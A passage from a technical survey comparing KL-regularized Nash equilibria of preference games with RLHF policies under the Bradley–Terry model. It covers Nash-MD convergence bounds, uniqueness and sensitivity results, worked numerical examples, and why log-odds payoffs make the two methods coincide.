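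Under Bradley–Terry, the Nash policies are all the mixtures over T, the set of responses with the highest reward. The mixture closest to μ keeps μ's relative probabilities within T:

π(y) = μ(y) / μ(T) for y in T, and zero elsewhere,

where μ(T) is the total probability that μ gives to T. If two wordings of the best answer have probabilities 0.03 and 0.01 under μ, the limit gives them 3/4 and 1/4. As the previous section noted, RLHF settles ties in the same way when β is very small, so it has the same limit. A tie that left the unpenalized methods free to choose different policies no longer separates them.

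The limits can differ when no Bradley–Terry reward fits the preferences. In the earlier example of an even split between y1 and y2, the game's limit with a uniform μ gives each probability 1/2, while RLHF's limit puts all probability on y1, which has the higher fitted reward.

The Nash policy closest to μ is not always μ restricted to some set of responses. Suppose the three-rater cycle has a fourth response, a rewording of y3 that raters treat exactly like y3. Every Nash policy then gives 1/3 to y1, 1/3 to y2 and 1/3 to the two wordings of y3 together, and any split between the wordings is allowed. If μ gives each of the four responses 1/4, the closest Nash policy gives each wording 1/6. The preferences fix these three shares, and μ determines only how the two wordings divide theirs.

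Vojnović proves a bound on how close π_τ is to being a Nash policy before the limit. No opponent beats π_τ with probability above

1/2 + τ·log(1/μ_min),

where μ_min is the smallest probability that μ gives to any response. For a short list of responses this is useful, but for whole texts it is often empty. A response of 100 words to which μ gives probability e^(−100) already makes the logarithm 100, and with τ = 0.008, the value Munos and colleagues chose for their summarization experiments, the bound exceeds one. A coefficient that looks small on the scale of win rates can therefore still be far from the limit.

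### Nash-MD

A simple way to look for the equilibrium is to repeatedly replace the policy with its best reply. Vojnović shows that this converges when τ is above 1/2, because any change in the opponent's policy then produces a smaller change in the best reply, at most 1/(2τ) times as large. Below 1/2, the policies can cycle forever even though the equilibrium is unique. The summarization experiments used a coefficient more than sixty times smaller than 1/2, so the convergence guarantee doesn't apply to penalties that small.

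Munos and colleagues propose Nash-MD, where MD stands for mirror descent, an optimization method that takes small steps and measures their size with a divergence such as KL. Each round has two steps. The algorithm first pulls the current policy π_t part of the way back to μ by taking a weighted geometric average:

m_t(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ)·μ(y)^(ητ),

where η is the step size. It then raises the probability of responses that do well against this mixture:

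π_{t+1}(y) ∝ m_t(y)·exp(η·P(y ≻ m_t)).

Older methods such as fictitious play guarantee convergence only for the average of all past policies, which for a language model would mean storing many copies of the network. With Nash-MD, the latest policy itself converges, and the opponent m_t depends only on the current policy and μ.

The proof shows that each round satisfies

KL(π_τ, π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ητ)·KL(π_τ, π_t) + 2η².

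The factor 1 − ητ brings the policy closer to the equilibrium, while the term 2η² allows for the error of taking a finite step. With a step size of 2/(τ(t + 2)) in round t, the distance after T rounds is at most

8/(τ²(T + 1)).

The τ² in the denominator has two causes. With a constant step size η, the bound on the distance never falls below about 2η/τ, so a smaller τ requires a smaller η to reach the same guarantee. Each step also removes a fraction ητ of the remaining distance, which shrinks with both η and τ. Halving τ therefore quadruples the number of rounds needed for the same guarantee.

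For τ = 0.1, the bound falls below 0.1 after about 8,000 rounds. For τ = 0.008, it takes about 1.25 million rounds. The RLHF baseline in the summarization experiments trained for only 10,000 steps. For a policy that stays at μ, the corresponding divergence KL(π_τ, μ) is at most 1/(2τ), or 62.5 when τ = 0.008, because π_τ must get at least 1/2 against μ in the penalized game. Nash-MD's guarantee improves on that only after about 2,000 rounds. These are worst-case figures and the algorithm may converge much faster, but the theory gives little assurance for weak penalties.

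The theorem also assumes exact win rates and a separate probability for each response. For language models, Munos and colleagues use gradient steps instead and tune the weight on μ in the mixture. In the summarization test, an AI judge preferred the model trained with a weight of 1/8 to one trained by pure self-play 59.2% of the time, and to one trained only against the starting model 83.7% of the time. These results support mixing the two opponents, but they don't measure how close any of the models came to the equilibrium.

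### Conversations, other penalties and noisy players

In a conversation, raters may judge only the finished exchange, and the model's reply at one turn affects what the user writes next. Lang and colleagues extend the game to this setting, with a penalty equal to the expected sum of the KL divergences at each turn. A player's payoff is no longer concave in its policy's probabilities at each turn, because the probability of reaching a later turn is a product of earlier ones, but it is concave in the policy's probabilities of reaching each point in the conversation. Averaging these probabilities for two policies gives the probabilities for some other policy, so Sion's theorem applies again.

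The equilibrium equation keeps its form, but uses the expected win rate of the whole conversation after a reply, minus the penalties still to come, instead of a single response's win rate. Lang and colleagues prove uniqueness indirectly, by showing that the sequence of policies their training algorithm produces converges to any equilibrium of the game. A sequence can't have two limits, so there is only one equilibrium. The result covers only the points in a conversation that μ can reach. Behaviour elsewhere never affects the payoff, so the game doesn't determine it. The same results apply to a single response written one token at a time, with each token as a turn.

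Other penalties can also make the equilibrium unique. Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*, use a preference game to find the best AI agents for a given task. They allow any penalty that is smooth and strongly convex, meaning that its curvature is at least some constant κ > 0. The equilibrium is then unique, and a change in the payoffs moves it by at most 1/κ times the size of the change. Their assumptions exclude the KL penalty, whose slope is infinite where a probability is zero, but the uniqueness argument gives a similar bound for KL directly. Suppose that two preference models differ by at most δ on every pair of responses, and let p and q be their equilibria with the same μ and τ. Write D for the sum of |p(y) − q(y)| over all responses. Repeating the uniqueness proof with different preferences on the two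 sides leaves a remainder of at most δ·D, so

τ·[KL(p, q) + KL(q, p)] ≤ δ·D.

Pinsker's inequality says that each divergence is at least D²/2. The left side is therefore at least τ·D², and D ≤ δ/τ.

This matters because developers have to estimate preferences. Without a penalty, a tiny error in a near-tie can move all the probability from one response to another. With τ = 0.1, an error of 0.01 on every pair changes D by at most 0.1, where completely different policies have D = 2. With τ = 0.008, the limit is 1.25, a much weaker guarantee. A smaller penalty keeps the equilibrium unique but makes it more sensitive to errors in the preference model.

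When μ is uniform, the equilibrium equation also defines a logit quantal response equilibrium. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced quantal response equilibria in 1995 to describe people who play games imperfectly. These players choose better actions more often than worse ones, and τ measures the noise in their choices. A non-uniform μ adds a prior tendency toward some responses. Economists treat the noise as a hypothesis about human behaviour, whereas in training the developer chooses τ to keep the model near μ.

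### Several agents with different preferences

Uniqueness can fail when the players have different raters. Vojnović studies a network of agents, each with its own preference probabilities, reference policy and penalty coefficient (which he writes as β). Each agent compares its responses with a weighted average of the policies of the agents it observes. At a fixed point, every agent's policy is its best reply to that average. Brouwer's theorem still guarantees at least one fixed point, but there may be more than one.

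The equilibrium may not be unique when two agents have opposite preferences. Suppose the first agent's raters prefer y1 to y2, y2 to y3, and y3 to y1, each with probability 2/3, while the second agent's raters have the reverse preferences. Each agent observes only the other, both coefficients are 0.05, and both reference policies are uniform. If the second agent mostly plays y2, the first agent's best reply is mostly y1. The second agent's best reply to y1 is mostly y2, because its raters prefer y2 to y1. These replies form a fixed point in which each agent gives its favoured response about 96% of the probability. By symmetry, there are two more such fixed points, and a fourth where both agents play uniformly. The two agents gain and lose together, so the preference terms in the uniqueness proof no longer cancel as they do in the ordinary preference game, where one player's gain is the other's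 loss. Vojnović gives another example with two agents and three fixed points.

He proves two sufficient conditions for a unique fixed point. The first is that every agent's coefficient is above 1/2, which makes each agent's reaction smaller than the changes it reacts to. A more general form of this condition lets some coefficients be smaller if larger ones elsewhere in the network compensate. The second condition allows any positive coefficients and different reference policies, but it requires all agents to share the same preference probabilities and their attention to be reversible, as it is when any two agents give each other equal weight. The preference terms then cancel in pairs, as they do in the two-player game.

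If the agents also share a reference policy and a coefficient, there is exactly one fixed point where they all use the same policy. That policy is π_τ, regardless of the network. But if attention is non-reversible and the coefficient is 1/2 or less, Vojnović's conditions don't rule out other fixed points where the agents' policies differ.

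## With a KL penalty the two differ even under Bradley–Terry

Each β > 0 gives one RLHF policy π_β, and each τ > 0 gives one regularized Nash policy π_τ. Under Bradley–Terry, when there is a single prompt with two possible responses, every π_τ equals π_β for some β, so the game produces no policy that RLHF can't. This fails for most sets of three or more responses. Even with two responses, the right β depends on how strongly raters prefer one to the other, so no single β works for all prompts.

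### A constraint that separates the objectives

Munos and colleagues show that the objectives can disagree even without a KL penalty if the set of allowed policies is restricted. They take the three-response example with rewards 0, log 9 and log 2, and allow only policies that give y1 exactly twice the probability of y2. Every such policy mixes y3 with the policy (2/3, 1/3, 0), so finding the best one only requires comparing those two.

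The mixture has an expected reward of (1/3)·log 9 ≈ 0.732, and y3 has a reward of log 2 ≈ 0.693. Maximizing reward therefore selects the mixture. But the chance that a rater prefers y3 to a draw from the mixture is

(2/3)·(2/3) + (1/3)·(2/11) = 50/99 ≈ 0.505,

so y3 is the Nash policy among the allowed ones.

y2's advantage over y3 is relatively larger in log-odds than in win probability. Against y3, y2 has log-odds of +1.50 and y1 has −0.69, so y2's advantage is more than twice y1's disadvantage, which is enough to make up for y1 appearing twice as often. In win probability, y2 is 31.8 percentage points above one half and y1 is 16.7 points below it. That advantage is slightly less than twice the disadvantage, so the mixture loses to y3.

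With the reward of y3 fixed at log 2, the two objectives disagree only when the odds of y2 against y1 are between 8 to 1 and 10 to 1. Below that range, y3 is optimal under both, and above it, the mixture is. Munos and colleagues use odds of 9 to 1, which fall inside the range.

The disagreement becomes much more robust if we change the constraint slightly, so that y1 must have three times the probability of y2. Even if y2 beat y3 every time, the mixture would win only (3/4)·(1/3) + 1/4 = 1/2 of its comparisons with y3. Under Bradley–Terry, y2 sometimes loses to y3, so the mixture wins less than half and y3 is the Nash policy however good y2 is. But the mixture's expected reward is a quarter of y2's reward, which can grow without limit. Reward maximization therefore selects the mixture whenever the odds of y2 against y1 exceed 16 to 1, and the two policies differ at all such odds.

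A KL penalty doesn't fix the ratio between two responses' probabilities. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves that, for both RLHF and the game, penalizing the divergence is equivalent to capping KL(π, μ), with a suitable penalty coefficient for each cap. Determining whether such a cap also separates the two objectives requires another calculation.

### How each method reweights the reference policy

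Vojnović puts the two solutions side by side. In the notation used so far, they are

π_β(y) ∝ μ(y)·exp(r(y)/β) and π_τ(y) ∝ μ(y)·exp(P(y ≻ π_τ)/τ).

Both methods multiply each response's probability under μ by a factor, often called a tilt. In RLHF the tilt depends on the response's reward, and in the game it depends on the response's win rate against the equilibrium policy.

Every regularized Nash policy π_τ is therefore also the RLHF policy with coefficient τ whose reward for a response y is its win rate against π_τ, P(y ≻ π_τ). A developer can't use this to avoid solving the game, because computing the reward requires π_τ. This reward also changes with μ and τ, whereas the Bradley–Terry reward depends only on the raters.

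The two tilts always rank responses in the same order under Bradley–Terry. A response with a higher reward wins more often against every opponent, including π_τ, so it gets the larger factor in both formulas. Responses with equal rewards get equal factors, so both methods leave their relative probability as it was under μ. The methods can differ only in how much they raise the probability of a higher-reward response relative to a lower-reward one.

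RLHF and the game can tilt the policy by very different amounts. Rewards have no upper limit, so RLHF can change the relative probability of two responses by any factor, while the game can change it by a factor of at most exp(1/τ) because win rates lie between zero and one. In an example of Vojnović's, a reward gap of 1 gives a win probability of 0.73 and a gap of 6 gives 0.998, which is only about twice as far above 0.5.

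With τ = 0.1, the largest possible factor is e^10, or about 22,000. A response that is 100,000 times less likely than another under μ therefore stays less likely in the game, even if every rater prefers it. Under RLHF with β = 0.4, it becomes more likely than the other once its reward is more than 4.6 higher, which corresponds to a 99% preference.

Zhang and Ranganath's *Preference learning made easy* (2025) places both kinds of tilt in one family, building on work by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues. They fix an opponent, apply an increasing function h to each win probability, and average the result over the opponent's responses. With a KL penalty, the optimal policy is proportional to μ(y) × exp(average / KL coefficient). If h leaves the probability unchanged, the average is the ordinary win rate. If h is the log-odds, the policy is the RLHF policy under Bradley–Terry. Under Bradley–Terry,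 the choice of h affects the optimal policy only when there is a penalty. In their illustration, which uses a coefficient of 0.1 for both policies, RLHF gives a visibly sharper distribution than the policy based on win probability.

The notation in some papers hides this difference. In *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) use τ for the coefficient in both the RLHF objective and the game, and describe the two objectives as similar in spirit. But the same value of τ gives a much weaker penalty in RLHF, where it divides a log-odds, than in the game, where it divides a probability.

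### Two responses

Suppose raters prefer y1 to y2 with probability p. As the earlier formulas show, RLHF multiplies the relative probability of y1 by the odds p/(1 − p) raised to the power 1/β, and the game multiplies it by exp((p − 1/2)/τ). Setting the two factors equal and taking logarithms gives

β = τ·logit(p)/(p − 1/2), where logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)).

This conversion follows from the published formulas but does not come from any of the papers named above. The same is true of the variations on the constrained example and of the numerical comparisons and approximations in the rest of this section.

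For a single pair, then, a matching β always exists, and it depends on p but not on μ. When p is close to one half, β must be about four times τ. The ratio β/τ is 4.39 at p = 0.75, 5.49 at p = 0.9, and 9.38 at p = 0.99. It grows without limit as p approaches one, because the log-odds keep rising while p − 1/2 can't exceed one half.

The table uses a uniform μ and sets τ = 0.25 and β = 1 so that the two methods nearly agree when raters are almost evenly split.

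| Raters who prefer y1 | Probability of y1 in the game | Probability of y1 under RLHF | β that would match the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.599 | 0.600 | 1.01 |
| 75% | 0.731 | 0.750 | 1.10 |
| 90% | 0.832 | 0.900 | 1.37 |
| 99% | 0.877 | 0.990 | 2.34 |
| 99.9% | 0.880 | 0.999 | 3.46 |

With β = 1 and a uniform μ, the RLHF policy chooses y1 exactly as often as raters prefer it. The game's policy stays close to the RLHF policy while the preference is weak, but levels off as it strengthens and never gives y1 more than 88%. This is because the game's factor can't exceed exp(1/(2τ)) = e² with two responses.

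Developers normally use one coefficient β for a whole training run. Suppose raters split 60 to 40 on a pair of responses to one prompt, and 99 to 1 on a pair for another. With β = 1.01, the RLHF policy matches the game's policy on the first prompt but is too sharp on the second, while with β = 2.34 it matches on the second but is too flat on the first. To match on both, a developer would have to set β separately for each prompt, according to how far apart the rewards of its two responses are.

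The two-response formula also covers some larger sets. If every response is either right or wrong, with one reward for all right answers and another for all wrong ones, and raters prefer a right answer to a wrong one with probability p, then a right answer's win rate exceeds a wrong answer's by p − 1/2 against any opponent. The same β then matches the game for the whole set, however many responses it contains, but the match fails once there is a third level of reward.

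### Three responses

The three-response example has three different rewards. With a uniform μ and τ = 0.25, y1, y2 and y3 have probabilities of about 0.127, 0.675 and 0.197 in the game's equilibrium. We can verify this by averaging the entries of the preference table over that policy, which gives win rates of 0.197 for y1, 0.614 for y2 and 0.306 for y3. Dividing these by 0.25 and exponentiating gives 2.20, 11.65 and 3.41, and dividing each by their total gives the same three probabilities.

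RLHF with β = 1 gives probabilities of 0.083, 0.750 and 0.167. This policy is sharper than the game's, as expected from the table for two responses, and a larger β would bring it closer. The two policies would match exactly only if a single β reproduced the game's relative probabilities for every pair of responses.

| Pair | Reward gap | Win-rate gap in equilibrium | Relative probability in the game | β that would match |
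|---|---|---|---|---|
| y2 against y1 | 2.197 | 0.417 | 5.30 | 1.32 |
| y3 against y1 | 0.693 | 0.109 | 1.55 | 1.58 |
| y2 against y3 | 1.504 | 0.307 | 3.42 | 1.22 |

Each pair requires a different β, so no RLHF policy for this reward and μ equals the game's policy. The preferences follow Bradley–Terry exactly and both policies are exact solutions, so the difference is not due to a poor model or imperfect training.

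The pair y3 and y1 requires the largest β, although its reward gap is the smallest. This is because the equilibrium policy plays y2 about two thirds of the time, and y2 usually beats both responses, which shrinks the difference between their win rates. Against y2, y3 wins only 8 percentage points more often than y1, compared with 17 points against y1 or y3. RLHF uses the same reward gap, log 2, regardless of the policy.

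Training against μ instead of an equilibrium opponent separates the effect of the opponent from the effect of the payoff scale. Zhang and Ranganath's formula then gives probabilities of 0.121, 0.669 and 0.210. The values of β that match the three pairs are 1.28, 1.25 and 1.30, in the order of the table. They still differ because win probability isn't proportional to reward, but they differ much less than before, so most of the mismatch in this example comes from the opponent moving toward y2.

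The policies do coincide at one value of τ. A single β can match only if the win-rate gap between y2 and y1 is log 9 / log 2 ≈ 3.17 times the gap between y3 and y1. This ratio is about 3.09 when τ is very large, because the equilibrium stays close to uniform. It approaches 4.89 when τ is very small, because the equilibrium puts almost all its probability on y2. The ratio reaches the required value at τ ≈ 1.96, where the game's policy equals the RLHF policy with β ≈ 10.1.

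That policy gives the three responses probabilities of 0.302, 0.375 and 0.323, so it is still close to μ. It is the only match in this example, because the condition on the ratio holds exactly once along the path of RLHF policies. Any other τ gives a policy that RLHF can't reproduce. With four different rewards, two such conditions would have to hold at the same τ, which would be an unusual coincidence.

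Under Bradley–Terry, the KL-regularized Nash and RLHF policies therefore generally differ, though they coincide in some cases. There isn't always a β for which the RLHF policy matches the Nash policy.

### When β ≈ 4τ is a good approximation

The ratio of four for mild preferences comes from the slope of the logistic function at zero. For small x,

σ(x) ≈ 1/2 + x/4.

If all the reward gaps are small, this gives

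P(y ≻ π) ≈ 1/2 + [r(y) − r̄]/4,

where r̄ is the expected reward under π. The opponent now affects every response's win rate by the same amount, and this shared amount disappears when the probabilities are made to sum to one. What remains is a tilt of exp(r(y)/(4τ)), which is the RLHF tilt with β = 4τ. The game's policy is then close to an RLHF policy, and the equilibrium calculation adds very little.

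The next term in the expansion is −x³/48, where x is the reward gap, so the slope falls as the gap widens. For two responses, the exact ratio of β to τ is about 4·(1 + x²/12). This ratio stays within 5% of four as long as fewer than about 68% of raters prefer the better response. In the three-response example, the rule gives β = 1, but the values required for the pairs in the table range from 1.22 to 1.58.

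The error is always in the same direction because the slope of the logistic function is never more than 1/4. Against any opponent, a reward gap of x therefore gives a win-rate gap of at most x/4, so RLHF with β = 4τ changes the relative probability of each pair at least as much as the game does. If a developer sets the two coefficients equal, the exponent for each pair is at least four times as large in RLHF as in the game, which explains the sharper RLHF distribution in Zhang and Ranganath's illustration.

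It isn't enough for two responses to be close to each other in reward. They must also be close to the responses that the opponent plays. At a win probability P, the slope of the logistic function is P(1 − P). For two responses with nearly equal rewards, the matching coefficient is therefore about

β ≈ τ / (the average of P(1 − P) over the opponent's responses),

where P is their chance of beating each of those responses. If they win about half their comparisons, this gives 4τ again. If they win 10%, or 90%, it gives about 11τ, and at 1% or 99% it gives about 101τ.

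Suppose one response beats the opponent's usual choice 2% of the time and another beats it 1% of the time. Their reward gap is 0.70, which means the first beats the second about two times in three. With τ = 0.1, the game raises the ratio of the first's probability to the second's by about 11% from its value under μ, while RLHF with β = 4τ = 0.4 multiplies that ratio by 5.8. The game thus leaves responses that nearly always lose in roughly the proportions they had under μ, while RLHF still favors the better ones.

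The approximation also needs more care when τ is very small, because dividing by τ magnifies any error in the win rate. With τ = 0.008, even a 60% preference makes the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the other's about 19% higher under RLHF at β = 4τ than in the game. If μ is uniform, this difference is negligible because both methods choose the preferred response almost every time. It can matter if μ favours the other response so strongly that the two responses end up with similar probabilities.

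### Policies at the same distance from μ

Since β and τ have different units, comparing the policies at the same divergence from μ is fairer than comparing them at the same coefficient. Halpern and colleagues do this in their survey, comparing the regularized equilibrium with the best policy whose divergence from μ is no larger. Under Bradley–Terry with one shared reward, that best policy is the RLHF policy with the same divergence, because RLHF maximizes expected reward for a given KL(π, μ).

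In the three-response example, the game's policy has a divergence of 0.250. RLHF reaches the same divergence at β ≈ 1.28, with probabilities of 0.120, 0.672 and 0.207, each within one percentage point of the game's. The expected reward is 1.621 for RLHF and 1.620 for the game. The game's policy beats the RLHF policy in 50.01% of comparisons, a difference too small for raters to notice.

The gap can be much larger when one response has a high reward but is rare under μ. Let the rewards of y1, y2 and y3 be 0, 5 and 20, and let μ give y3 a probability of 0.0001 and divide the rest equally between y1 and y2. The table compares the game's policy at τ = 0.1 with the RLHF policy that has the same divergence, 0.755.

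| | y1 | y2 | y3 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 5 | 20 | |
| Reference policy μ | 0.49995 | 0.49995 | 0.0001 | 2.50 |
| Game, τ = 0.1 | 0.008 | 0.965 | 0.028 | 5.37 |
| RLHF, β ≈ 2.43 | 0.105 | 0.818 | 0.078 | 5.64 |

The RLHF policy plays the best response, y3, almost three times as often as the game's policy does, but it also plays the worst response, y1, 13 times as often. Moving from y2 to y3 increases the reward three times as much as moving from y1 to y2, but each move raises the win rate by about 0.5 against an opponent that mostly plays y2. Raising y3's probability from 0.0001 adds a lot of KL divergence, so the game's policy gains more by almost eliminating y1.

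The RLHF policy has the higher expected reward, but the game's policy wins 52.2% of their direct comparisons. Preferring the RLHF policy means believing that the size of a reward gap still matters once the winner is almost certain, which is true if the reward represents a real benefit on that scale. But comparisons give little evidence about gaps of that size. A win probability of 99.9% corresponds to a gap of 6.9, and one of 99.9999% to a gap of 13.8, and telling them apart requires thousands of comparisons of the same pair. The RLHF policy changes greatly between those two cases, while the game's policy hardly changes.

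*Distortion of AI Alignment* gives a lower bound on how much of the achievable reward the game keeps. Suppose rewards range from 0 to L. At the same divergence, the regularized Nash policy has at least a fraction

(2/L)·(1 − e^(−L))/(1 + e^(−L))

of the best possible expected reward, apart from sampling error. The theorem also covers populations whose members have different rewards, so it allows for cases much worse than a single shared reward. In the three-response example, where L = log 9, it guarantees 73%, and the actual figure is above 99.9%. With rewards of 0, 5 and 20, it guarantees only 10%, and the actual figure is 95%. The bound becomes weaker as L grows, for the same reason that the tilts separate: win rates level off and rewards don't.

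### What this means for experiments

A comparison between RLHF and the game depends on the KL coefficients chosen for each. In their summarization experiments, Munos and colleagues tried five coefficients for RLHF, from 0.01 to 0.2, and four for the game, from 0.005 to 0.02. They selected 0.05 for RLHF and 0.008 for the game, a ratio of 6.25. By the two-response formula, these penalties are equally strong only for a pair on which about 94% of raters agree. For mild preferences, the matching RLHF coefficient would have been 0.032, so RLHF's penalty was more than 50% stronger than the game's. This is another reason to be cautious about the game-trained model's 59.8% win rate over RLHF, although the conversion is only a rough guide to training runs that used separately fitted models.

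Zhang and Ranganath test the payoff scale more directly. They trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, on two datasets of human comparisons that they relabelled with a judge model. They used the win probability, its logarithm or its log-odds as the payoff, with KL coefficients from 0.001 to 1. The opponent was always the starting model, so the experiments don't cover the equilibrium.

No payoff scale was consistently best. With a coefficient of 1, win-probability runs beat the starting model in 43% to 54% of comparisons. Exact optimization could not have done much better. If all raters shared one strict ranking of a very large number of individually rare responses, the optimal policy would win 1/(e − 1), or about 58%, of comparisons. Log-odds runs with the same coefficient won 46% to 69%, which fits the prediction that a given coefficient is a weaker penalty on that scale.

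The exact optimum never does worse than the starting model on the payoff it maximizes, so the results below 50% must come from imperfect training or errors in the estimated preferences. Some of these runs used the judge's own preferences, so estimation errors can't explain their results when the payoff is the win probability. Across all the runs, the training loss predicted the final win rate better than the payoff scale or the coefficient did. For models of this size, imperfect training could easily hide a difference between the two ideal policies as small as the one in the three-response example.

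## Log-odds payoffs make the two identical

Under Bradley–Terry, the regularized Nash policy differs from the RLHF policy because the game's payoff is the probability of winning each comparison. If the payoff is instead the log-odds of winning, the game's equilibrium is the RLHF policy for every reference policy and every penalty β.

### Why the game separates

Write the log-odds payoff for a pair of responses as

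ℓ(y, y') = log[P(y ≻ y') / (1 − P(y ≻ y'))],

and let ℓ(π, π') be its average over draws from the two policies. With penalties, the first player's payoff is

ℓ(π, π') − β·KL(π, μ) + β·KL(π', μ).

Swapping the responses flips the sign of ℓ, so the players' payoffs sum to zero. Under Bradley–Terry, ℓ(y, y') = r(y) − r(y'), and the payoff becomes

[Σ π(y)·r(y) − β·KL(π, μ)] − [Σ π'(y)·r(y) − β·KL(π', μ)] = J(π) − J(π'),

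where J is the RLHF objective. The first player has no influence on J(π'), so the best policy is the maximizer of J, which is π_β, whatever the opponent does. The second player faces the same problem. Both therefore play π_β, and this is the only equilibrium.

Ye and colleagues note in a remark that, under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds game splits into two separate reward-maximization problems. They kept the win probability as their payoff "mostly for historical reasons" and expect their analysis to carry over to log-odds with slight changes. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove the fixed-opponent version from the previous section.

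In the three-response example, y3's win-probability advantage over y1 roughly halves when the opponent plays y2, but its log-odds advantage is log 2 against every opponent. Repeated best replies therefore reach the equilibrium of the log-odds game in one step, whereas they can cycle forever in the ordinary game.

The logarithm has to come before the averaging. Suppose a developer first computes the overall win rate P(π ≻ π') and then pays its log-odds. When both players use the same policy, the win rate is 1/2, where the log-odds function has slope 4. Any such equilibrium therefore satisfies

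π(y) ∝ μ(y)·exp(4·P(y ≻ π)/β),

which is the equation for the ordinary regularized Nash policy with τ = β/4. Taking the log-odds of the average thus changes only the coefficient. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, use the order that the identity requires. They compute a log-odds score for each pair of responses and then average the scores.

### Only log-odds will do

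No other payoff has this property, apart from a change of scale or an added constant. Suppose the game pays Ψ(P(y ≻ y')) for some function Ψ, with penalty coefficient τ. Suppose also that both players use π_β in equilibrium for all rewards and all reference policies, with β and τ fixed. Since π_β is a best reply to itself,

π_β(y) ∝ μ(y)·exp(g(y)/τ), where g(y) = Σ π_β(y')·Ψ(P(y ≻ y'))

and the sum runs over y'. But π_β(y) is also proportional to μ(y)·exp(r(y)/β). Comparing the two formulas for any two responses y and z gives

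Σ π_β(y')·[Ψ(P(y ≻ y')) − Ψ(P(z ≻ y'))] = (τ/β)·(r(y) − r(z)).

Now hold the rewards fixed and vary μ. Any policy π that gives every response some probability is the RLHF policy for a suitable reference, namely μ(y) ∝ π(y)·exp(−r(y)/β). The equation must therefore hold with any such π in place of π_β. The left side is an average of the brackets with weights π(y'), and it can stay the same for all weights only if every bracket has the same value. Each bracket therefore equals the right side. Taking y' = z and writing x for r(y) − r(z),

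Ψ(σ(x)) − Ψ(1/2) = (τ/β)·x.

The gap x can be any number, so

Ψ(t) = Ψ(1/2) + (τ/β)·log(t/(1 − t)).

This proof, the remark about averaging and the worked numbers below follow from the published formulas but do not come from the papers named here.

The constant Ψ(1/2) does not affect play, and the factor τ/β only sets the units of the payoff. On the Elo scale used for chess ratings, for example, 400 points correspond to a factor of ten in the odds. A payoff in Elo points is therefore about 174 times the log-odds, so a penalty coefficient of 174 on that scale gives the RLHF policy with β = 1.

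The proof requires the same β and τ for all rewards. Otherwise, using raw win probabilities as payoffs would also make the two policies identical for any single pair of responses, because some β always matches a given τ. The proof also assumes the Bradley–Terry link. Under Thurstone's model, recovering differences in the true reward would require applying the inverse normal distribution function to the win probability.

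### Other payoffs when there is no penalty

Without a penalty, the choice of payoff matters much less. Shi and colleagues study the game with payoff Ψ(P) and find exactly which functions Ψ guarantee three properties. They assume that no two responses split the raters evenly and, for the second and third properties, that Ψ is continuous at 1/2.

All three properties require Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for every t below 1/2. The table gives the additional condition for each.

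| Property of the first player's equilibrium policy | Additional condition on Ψ |
|---|---|
| It always plays the Condorcet winner if there is one | Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(1/2) for t above 1/2 |
| It also mixes responses whenever there is no Condorcet winner | Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) ≥ 2Ψ(1/2) for all t |
| It plays only responses in the Smith set | Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2) for all t |

The Smith set is the smallest nonempty set of responses in which every member beats every response outside the set. A Condorcet winner, if one exists, is the only member. If three responses beat each other in a cycle and all three beat a fourth, the set contains those three.

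An earlier section explained why the condition for Condorcet consistency is sufficient. It is also necessary, as an example with two responses shows. Suppose y1 beats y2 with probability t > 1/2, so y1 is the Condorcet winner. If Ψ(1 − t) were at least Ψ(1/2), the first player could guarantee Ψ(1/2) by always playing y2 and couldn't guarantee more by always playing y1, so the Condorcet winner would not be the only solution. If instead Ψ(t) were below Ψ(1/2), always playing y1 would guarantee only Ψ(t), and the player could guarantee more by occasionally playing y2.

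The logarithm of the win probability, one of the payoffs that Zhang and Ranganath tested, meets this condition but fails the other two. Suppose y1, y2 and y3 form a cycle in which each beats the next 90% of the time, and each beats y4 60% of the time. Against an opponent who mixes the cycle equally, any of the three averages

(log 0.5 + log 0.9 + log 0.1)/3 ≈ −1.03,

while y4 gets log 0.4 ≈ −0.92. The first player therefore always plays y4, although it loses to every other response. The logarithm punishes a heavy defeat so much that a reliable narrow loss is better than a gamble between heavy wins and heavy defeats.

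A payoff that over-rewards big wins fails differently. Suppose there are two cycles of three responses, again with 90% wins inside each cycle, and every response in the upper cycle beats every response in the lower one 55% of the time. If the payoff is the square of the win probability, the first player mixes but plays responses from the lower cycle 26% of the time. The Smith set is the upper cycle, so this payoff meets the condition for mixing but not the one for Smith consistency.

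When the sum condition holds with equality, any policy averages Ψ(1/2) against a copy of itself, and this is the value of the game. Suppose the first player sometimes plays a response outside the Smith set. The opponent can copy the part of the policy that lies inside the set, or play any member of the set if there is no such part. The first player then averages at most Ψ(1/2) with responses inside the set and strictly less with responses outside it, so their overall average is below the value of the game.

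Raw probabilities and log-odds both satisfy the equality, since t + (1 − t) = 1 and the log-odds of t and 1 − t sum to zero. Log-odds payoffs are finite only if every preference probability lies strictly between zero and one. Shi and colleagues describe the log-odds game as a natural extension of RLHF to preferences that don't fit Bradley–Terry. The game selects the Condorcet winner when there is one, but RLHF with a fitted reward may not.

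In a cycle, the two payoffs can still lead to different mixtures. Suppose y1 beats y2 with probability 0.99, y2 beats y3 with probability 0.6, and y3 beats y1 with probability 0.6. Each response's equilibrium probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, measured on the payoff's scale. This gives y3 a probability of 71% with raw probabilities and 85% with log-odds. Both favour y3 because y1 nearly always beats y2, the only response that beats y3. As the probability that y1 beats y2 approaches 1, y3's share approaches 100% with log-odds but never exceeds 5/7 with raw probabilities.

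The equality also restricts the preference model that a developer trains. If the model's estimates of P(y ≻ y') and P(y' ≻ y) don't sum to one, the trained policy may choose responses outside the Smith set, and Shi and colleagues warn that several models in use don't guarantee this sum. Zhang and colleagues guarantee it by representing each response as a vector and computing the log-odds for a pair with an operation that changes sign when the responses are swapped. If the vectors are (r(y), 1), the log-odds are r(y) − r(y'), so Bradley–Terry is a special case.

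### Preference matching

Some researchers want a policy that reproduces the spread of opinion instead of the majority's favourite. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call a policy preference matching if

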